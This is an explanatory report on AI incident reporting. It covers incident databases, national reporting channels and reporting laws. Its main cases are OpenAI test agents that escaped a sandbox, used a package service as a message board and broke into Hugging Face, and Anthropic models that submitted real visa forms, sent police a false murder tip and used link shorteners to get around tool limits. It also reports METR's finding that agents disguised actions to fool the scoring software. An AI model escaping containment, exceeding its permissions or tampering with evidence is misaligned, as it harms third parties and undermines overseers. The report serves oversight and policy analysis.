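| How the AI system relates to the event | Yes | Possibly a direct cause, but the city is still investigating |
| Supporting material | Yes | The city's notice |
| Severity | Yes | An incident if the crash damaged property, otherwise a hazard |
| Type of harm | Yes | Property, if there was damage |
| Date and country | No | 9 November 2026, Japan |
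| System name and version | No | ROii, made by Autonomous a2z; version unknown |
| Amount of harm | No | No injuries; cost of any damage unknown |
| Breadth of deployment | No | Pilot project |
| Level of autonomy | No | Unclear, though an operator and a safety officer were on board |
| Link to the AI model or its training data | No | Unknown |
| Action taken | No | Service suspended |

The city's notice is unusually precise for a public document, but it does not give enough information to answer even the form's mandatory question on severity with certainty. The bus hit a stone wall and was probably damaged, but the city does not mention any damage. Filling in the form makes this gap obvious, while someone reading a news story might never notice it.

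The other blanks matter more for preventing another crash. The bus may have miscalculated the width of the road, or the software may have given too much weight to the oncoming vehicle. The safety officer may have lacked the time or the authority to brake. Autonomous a2z could probably find out from the vehicle's records, but a journalist could not.

None of the 29 questions covers how much people use the system, such as the number of trips, miles or users. The question on breadth of deployment distinguishes a pilot project from widespread use. The bus crashed on its first day, which is more worrying than a crash after five years of daily service, but the report would include this only if the submitter thought to mention it in the description.

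### Why a count is not a rate

An incident appears in a database only if someone notices and reports it. The number of entries therefore depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how much of that harm becomes public. All three can change at once.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of an AI product | 1 million | 4 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 1,000 | 500 |
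| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that someone reports | 10% | 5% |
| Database entries | 100 | 100 |

The product has become twice as safe to use but harms twice as many people, while the database count stays the same. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the product needs the figures in the second and third rows, which cannot be determined from the count.

Editors' choices also affect the total. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. The search added cases that the international media had ignored, but Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland that took place in June 2021, about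 five years before it was added.

The OECD points out that although its monitor has received more entries, incidents and hazards have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. This puts alarming graphs of rising entries in context, but it does not show that AI has become safer. If newspapers published twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, the proportion would fall even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

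### Borrowing from public health

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because they rarely know how many people have a disease. They combine incomplete reports with other evidence to judge whether it is rare, spreading or established, and health authorities act on that judgment. In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues proposed doing the same for AI incidents, using six phases:

1. No evidence that the harm has occurred
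2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. Established, without effective controls
5. Established, but contained
6. Rare because controls work

Each phase would need a different response. Officials might only watch for a rare harm, but require companies to report one that was growing quickly.

The researchers wrote software to assign the phases. It corrects for delays in reporting and surges of media attention and, where possible, divides the number of incidents by the amount of use. They tested it on self-driving cars because they could compare the results with data from California, where companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their vehicles' mileage every year.

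The press-based data failed the test. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database had between zero and four incidents involving self-driving vehicles a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The software assigned the same phase to both sets of data in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

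The two sources did not cover quite the same kinds of incidents. The database includes some from outside California and some involving Teslas under a driver's supervision, while California also records minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The paper also describes the period as 85 months, although its dates span 74, and does not explain the discrepancy. The result is still strong evidence that the database cannot replace a compulsory register. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, belongs to the organisation that runs the database, so the researchers had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

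Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was flat, but the number per million miles driven appeared to fall. That decline was not statistically significant either, so it is only a hint that self-driving cars became safer.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should determine the phases, with the software's help. They read the database's entries themselves and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. But they already knew this history, and a panel that could identify turning points without knowing what happened later would be much more convincing.

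They also examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from the GitHub stars of eight popular tools. Programmers use these stars to bookmark software they like. After this adjustment, the level of reported incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, while the unadjusted count did not surge until 2023. The finding held when the researchers varied their assumptions, but stars are a poor measure of use, since one person may bookmark a tool and never open it while another uses it to make thousands of fake videos. The researchers accept that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk to any individual.

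### Events that never reach a database

Incidents during a company's own tests are the easiest to keep out of public view. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, developers soon found similar cases at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Database editors could not have added these cases while the companies were unaware of them.

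Some testing incidents become public because the victim reports them. In late October 2026, a company called Trajectory Labs was testing AI agents that tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI published an account, which became incident 1828. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which were involved. The system name would therefore be blank on the OECD's form, and a developer looking for failures of its own models would not find this incident.

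Openly available models create a different gap. A developer can see signs of trouble in a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot observe what people do with a model they have downloaded. Matias and Zhang cite an experiment by University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build products on a model and companies that use those products.

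Public databases probably also miss incidents at small organisations. Suppose a dental practice uses a downloaded model to answer emails, and the model sends one patient's records to another. The patient may complain to the practice, but the practice has little reason to tell anyone else, and journalists are unlikely to hear of it. Near misses are even harder to find, because often nobody outside the organisation has anything to complain about.

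### What people have used the databases for

The databases have influenced research and other reporting schemes. Perset and colleagues built the OECD's format partly from the AI Incident Database's categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's reports so that researchers can follow trends. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* republishes the yearly totals, with a warning that the true number is probably higher. In an appeal for sponsors, the AI Incident Database reported more than 400,000 active users in 2025.

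The press also uses the databases, sometimes less cautiously. Atherton's roundup of February 2026 covered 108 new incidents and, according to Abraham and colleagues, described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, they write, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The claim may well be true, but the "study" was a blog post about cases that editors had collected, which could not show how common the fraud was.

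These uses have made AI failures more visible. Showing that the databases made AI safer would require different evidence, such as a case in which a developer found an entry about a rival's product, tested its own product for the same fault and fixed it.

### Official channels in 24 countries

Governments can collect information that the press never sees. The World Internet Conference, a body based in China, surveyed how prepared 24 countries were to do so as of 31 August 2026. Thirteen were high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer. Researchers looked for public evidence of each country's arrangements for AI incidents and placed the country in one of five tiers.

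| Tier | What the evidence had to show |
|---|---|
| S | Everything in tier A, a formal way to pass on incident information, and either coverage of near misses or official responses to cases in public databases |
| A | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a record of officials receiving or handling a real AI incident since 2024 |
| B | A channel, a duty or a formal way to pass on information; or records of officials both handling incidents and responding to cases in public databases |
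| C | A record of officials either handling an incident or responding to a case in a public database |
| D | None of these |

Only about a quarter of the countries, or roughly six, reached tier A or S. About two-thirds had equally well-established arrangements for monitoring AI risks, about 40% for responding to incidents, and fewer than 30% for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. Many governments therefore monitor AI risks but lack a dependable way for companies or the public to report them.

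The tiers favour legal duties, so a country with a popular voluntary channel and no duty to report could not rise above tier B, even if it received more useful reports than a country in tier A. The researchers also counted an arrangement as missing if they found no public evidence of it, which penalises secretive governments. They counted EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so there may be fewer distinct reporting systems than countries. Researchers at Chinese institutions did most of the writing and China was among the countries assessed, but the survey does not rank countries overall.

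A government can reach a high tier without being able to calculate how often AI causes harm, because none of the survey's criteria for incident reporting covers whether officials collect figures on use, as California does when it asks for miles driven. Even a tier S country that received every report its law requires could be unable to tell whether incidents rose because AI became more dangerous or because more people used it.

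## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. Most of what the public knows comes from documents that the two companies and METR, the non-profit evaluator, chose to publish. These documents show in unusual detail what a developer reports when it has no clear legal duty to report.

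### Who found out what, and when

In the test, called ExploitGym, agents had to break into software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved they had succeeded. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents got out of the sandbox by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used this service as a message board.

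| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service, rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests | OpenAI, and the service's maker, JFrog, which OpenAI told about one flaw |
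| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut them off | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knew of OpenAI's role |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the companies compared evidence | Both companies |
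| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published separate reports | The public |

Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. According to the report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had powered the attacker's agents. OpenAI discovered the connection partly by luck, through a 19 July alert about agents that were attacking its own systems. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

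OpenAI's admission on 21 July is only modest evidence that developers will volunteer bad news. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and its investigators had found the internet address of OpenAI's package service in their evidence, so they might well have identified OpenAI without its help. By contrast, the public did not learn of the events of May and June until August, although agents had misused other people's Hugging Face credentials on 26 May.

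OpenAI disclosed more than it had to in its August report, particularly about the decision of 27 June. In an answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it had described formal plans for AI safety incidents, with on-call staff and thresholds for escalation. The on-call staff saw the warning two weeks before the breach, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The company now expects its responders to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

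Some of the disclosures led to repairs that other organisations could use. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package service to JFrog and helped it check the patches, which also protect JFrog's other customers. Hugging Face disclosed that safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked it from analysing its records of the attack, because they could not distinguish a victim from a hacker. It used a freely available Chinese model instead. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models (OpenAI, 2026).

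Hugging Face's chief executive also asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page reconstruction, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first statement. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

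### METR's investigation

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study how the agents had behaved. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

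About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with more safeguards. Of 533 agents that were using the board before the attack, more than 90% took part. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while others refused.

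Many of the agents were given tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the target software, but they predicted in their written reasoning that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flags. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

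METR's conclusion corrected OpenAI's first account. In July, OpenAI said that models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" had taken test answers from Hugging Face's database, and it did not mention agents communicating with one another. The difference affects how a developer would prevent a repeat. Moving the answers somewhere safer may be enough if agents are looking for answers, but agents trying to find out how a developer will grade them may attack any system that seems to hold a clue.

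METR also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of the records, or about 7%, contained actions that agents had disguised. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring software, not people. METR could not rule out subtler tampering. It had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

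### What depended on OpenAI's consent

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the nature of the test had contributed to it. They agreed that METR would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs.

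METR also depended on OpenAI for its data. At first OpenAI gave the researchers about 285 records, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a second, overlapping set of 1,196 that covered nearly every agent that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that it now had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR could check OpenAI's data this way only because OpenAI agreed to the third visit.

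OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained the research model. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI cut nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. Even an unpaid investigator can therefore face the pressure that Desai described among auditors.

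The most serious gap is that no outside investigator has publicly established what OpenAI's on-call staff had seen, whom they told or why they let the test continue. The public knows about the decision of 27 June only because OpenAI disclosed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers "did a good job" but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to a separate incident in May, which the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

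According to The Decoder, METR thinks that in a fuller inquiry, investigators should try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned changes would deal with the causes. They should also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### Three laws and their triggers

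American states and the EU had already written rules for reporting AI incidents. The rules differ in what triggers a report and how quickly the developer must send it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026 | Yes | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August |
| Trigger | Three kinds of incident involving actual harm, and one involving deception of the developer | The same four | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
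| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| What happened | Officials said the breach fell below the threshold | The law did not yet apply | OpenAI notified the authorities |

The New York dates and deadline come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the EU, a voluntary code of practice gives developers more exact deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

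Under California's SB 53, reportable incidents include the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if it results in death or injury (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign of losses on that scale.

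The remaining trigger, deception, requires the model to deceive its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each condition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, shortly after OpenAI's first statement. They thought the test condition was arguably met, because ExploitGym measured hacking and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They considered catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet.

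On 10 August, at a hearing in the state legislature, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR published its evidence of disguised actions 16 days later. That evidence strengthens the case for deception but may not be enough, because the agents were trying to fool scoring software, and it is debatable whether that software counts as the developer's "controls or monitoring". The condition about catastrophic risk is also open to argument. The law's definition mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which describes what happened, but it also requires the potential damage to be enormous.

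Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether an event qualifies, although a report is meant to start one. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement fairly describes what legislators wrote, but it does not explain why they would want to leave out an incident in which hundreds of agents escaped a developer's controls and attacked another company.

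The deadlines would have made little difference if OpenAI had discovered the incident on 20 July, because it had told the public by 21 July, before New York's 72 hours ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. A law requiring a report within 72 hours of the alert on 27 June could have mattered more, because the authorities would have heard by 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived on 12 July, when the attack was well under way. Even the 72-hour report would have helped only if officials had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests.

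A report under SB 53 would also have contained much less than OpenAI published. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without identifying the companies. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but access to these summaries is restricted too.

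OpenAI's notice to the EU does not prove that European law required one. The company may have believed it had to report the breach, or thought it wise to tell a regulator that was about to gain the power to fine it. The EU rules also do little to help others learn from incidents. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, the rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

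### Lawsuits and investigations after the disclosure

California's attorney general opened an investigation of the breach, and on 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The European Commission had already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents, and by December it was preparing the formal investigations that Stanciuc reported. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Members of the US Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

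The California case could make other developers' lawyers more cautious about incident reports. OpenAI published an account of warnings that its staff had seen and not acted on, which could help a plaintiff argue that the attack was foreseeable. If OpenAI had described only the technical flaws, the public would have learned less, but the company might have been easier to defend. Lawyers at a company that finds a similar warning in its own records may advise it to publish a shorter report.

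On the other hand, the lawsuit is about inadequate safeguards, not OpenAI's disclosure. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and had already gone to the police, so OpenAI would probably have faced a worse case a few months later if it had stayed silent. Legal action also gives developers a reason to prevent future breaches. Lawsuits are most likely to discourage reports of events that nobody outside has traced to the company, such as the agents' activity in May, because a company that stays silent about them may never be sued.

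OpenAI's position on regulation has changed. It opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach. Since the summer, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request may be sincere, but it also suits OpenAI, because the company has already suffered much of the harm that comes with disclosure and a wider duty would expose its competitors to the same harm.

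### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on 18 September, shortly before the new White House accord on outside audits. The brief makes seven recommendations, and the breach illustrates a reason for each.

| Recommendation | Gap in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Extend compulsory reporting to near misses | Agents reached the internet in May and took over an internal service in June, but the public learned of neither until August |
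| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | The main model was an internal research model, and customers never had access to it |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | METR could not examine OpenAI's decisions, safeguards or repairs |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out |
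| Specify what data developers must preserve | System resets erased parts of many records, and agents disguised actions in others |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI's frank account may help the people suing it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI made repairs on 5 and 6 July, restarted testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July |

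The last recommendation gets the least attention in debates about reporting, but it addresses the most damaging mistake in the case. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the route it knew about, told the manufacturer and resumed work. Within about a day, its agents had found another way out. A regulator with the right to ask why OpenAI thought the repair was sufficient might have delayed the restart, or it might have accepted the same explanation that satisfied OpenAI's managers.

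Tracing agents may be the hardest of the seven to put into practice. These agents used other people's accounts and worked through outside services, so any label OpenAI had attached to their activity would have had to survive both. OpenAI could more easily have kept reliable records and compared them with Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection four days after that announcement.

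### Objections to a wider duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum's worry about the volume of reports has some merit here, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs alone. If 1% of 50,000 agents tried something outside their limits and each attempt required a report, one test would generate 500 reports, and the important one could easily be missed. Legislators could avoid most of this by requiring one report per test and choosing triggers that are easy to recognise, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or entering another organisation's systems. Such a rule would be narrower than the federal guidance on control incidents, but it would have covered the events of late May.

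A duty to report what a company discovers can also reward companies for not looking. OpenAI had systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If a law's reporting deadline ran from the moment of discovery, a company without such monitoring would have less to report and more time to report it. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum standards for the risk assessments that lead to reports. Matias and Zhang similarly argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they propose making reports easier to file. They also object that the Act defines which models it covers by the resources used to train them, which is a poor guide to how much freedom an agent has or which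 tools it can use.

Engineers who are trying to stop an attack should not have to spend hours writing to regulators. Arnold and Llerena accept this, and suggest a simple notice at first and a full report once the event is over. OpenAI did something similar, publishing a short announcement the day after it discovered its role and a technical report five weeks later.

The hardest objection to answer is that compulsory reports may be worse than voluntary ones. OpenAI wrote at length for customers, researchers and critics. A company that is required to report may supply only a date and two guarded paragraphs. Arnold and Llerena would give the authorities power to demand more detail and to investigate. Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, along with safe harbours like those in other industries. These powers would cost money and require officials who can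 understand a thousand long records of AI agents at work. METR's three researchers could not read them all, even with OpenAI's help.

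## US guidance on control incidents and Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had, among other things, submitted visa applications on a live government website and sent the police a false tip about a murder. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, whereas OpenAI had admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach only after the victim made the attack public. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents, although a White House task force was by then insisting that developers were required to report them.

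### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
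- used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it fetches web pages with

Anthropic wrote that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier in the year. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The State Department and the Philadelphia police then gave their own accounts.

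In the visa case, the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems.

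The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a police page about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields blank (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

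| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | 18 July | |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 9 |
| Anthropic and the police meet | 8 October | 1 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 1 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. If a rule had required Anthropic to notify the police within a day of discovery, they would still have waited 73 days, so only better monitoring could have prevented most of the delay.

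The nine days are a small share of the total, but they are hard to excuse. Anthropic could have sent a two-sentence warning before it finished investigating. If detectives had taken the tip seriously, they could have spent those days on a lead that Anthropic knew was false.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), which carries an AFP report, includes no direct reply from Anthropic to the criticism. It reports that Anthropic shut down the automated test, added a validation step for future ones, and turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. IANS describes the internet restriction more narrowly, as covering only some types of access.

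### Searching 481 million transcripts

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while assembling records for METR. It then found a fourth break-in, from January.

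Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software had flagged for signs of internet access. A person spending one minute on each of those would have needed about 77 working years. The scan found no other incidents as severe as the four break-ins, and Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. A search for break-ins could easily miss a model filling in a public form.

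A second October disclosure concerned tests by UK AISI. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had published its own report 80 days earlier, on 4 August, so Anthropic was adding an analysis of the model's behaviour to an incident that was already public. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already required reporting.

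Anthropic's disclosure of the false tip is better evidence than OpenAI's July admission that developers will volunteer bad news. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, since nobody had connected an unsigned form in a spam folder with an AI company. Other pressures may have contributed. Anthropic signed the White House accord the day after it discovered the tip, and later in October it filed to sell shares to the public, which makes concealing known problems riskier. But the federal guidance and the task force's demand cannot explain the disclosure, because both came after Anthropic had told the agencies.

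### Ten practices in five stages

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The table applies its ten practices to the false tip.

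| Stage | Practices | What they could mean for the false tip |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Restrict which websites the model can reach, and forbid it to submit forms |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Raise an alert when a test agent submits a form, and test that the alert works |
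| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Save what the model wrote, and stop the test |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Keep the internet off until the monitors catch similar behaviour |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Tell the police, inform federal officials and publish an account |

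Under the first practice, the agencies recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires, through a monitored gateway and, where possible, a strict list of approved sites. They also advise developers to limit communication between agents, be able to cut an agent off quickly, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes. OpenAI let hundreds of agents share a message board, which a developer following this advice would have been less likely to do.

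The agencies also recommend telling agents clearly what their task and its limits are. Anthropic had given Haiku several specific prohibitions, but the model did something they did not cover. Adding more prohibitions would help only until a model did something else that the list omitted. A list of approved websites would be safer, but it would conflict with the purpose of a test that sends a model to random pages.

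The second practice is staff preparation. Developers should define incidents and near misses in advance, score their severity, hold drills and work with outside auditors. They should also give outsiders a way to report an agent's behaviour. This could speed up detection, because a website owner may notice strange activity before the developer does. But the owner would need to know whose agent it was, and nothing in the false tip identified Anthropic.

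Anthropic's decision to disconnect its tests closely resembles practice 7, but Anthropic announced it a week before the agencies published the guidance, so the guidance did not prompt it. Evidence that the guidance had an effect would have to come from later changes, such as a developer adopting a monitoring rule it had not used before 16 October. NSA (2026) "strongly encourage[s]" every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, but no organisation has to report whether it has.

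### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and may be meant either to define the task or to keep humans in charge. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

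A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If an Anthropic engineer had noticed in April, before the model submitted any applications, that the practice visa form sometimes failed to load while the model could still reach the real one, that would have been a near miss.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An attacker can direct an agent by hiding commands in a web page or by training a secret trigger into the model. The agencies treat the agent's response as instructed, so they do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. The agent in the earlier hospital example copied passwords because an attacker had planted the instruction, so this is not a control incident under the guidance, regardless of how much harm results.

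This exclusion makes sense because the two problems need different fixes. The hospital's developer has to block hidden instructions and help find the attacker, whereas Anthropic had to ask why its own model invented a witness. The two problems can be hard to tell apart, because an operator may need to read the agent's full record to learn whether anybody planted an instruction. An agent might also follow a planted instruction to open a file and then break into another computer without being instructed to, in which case the break-in could still be a control incident.

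The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information, so one event can be both.

| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
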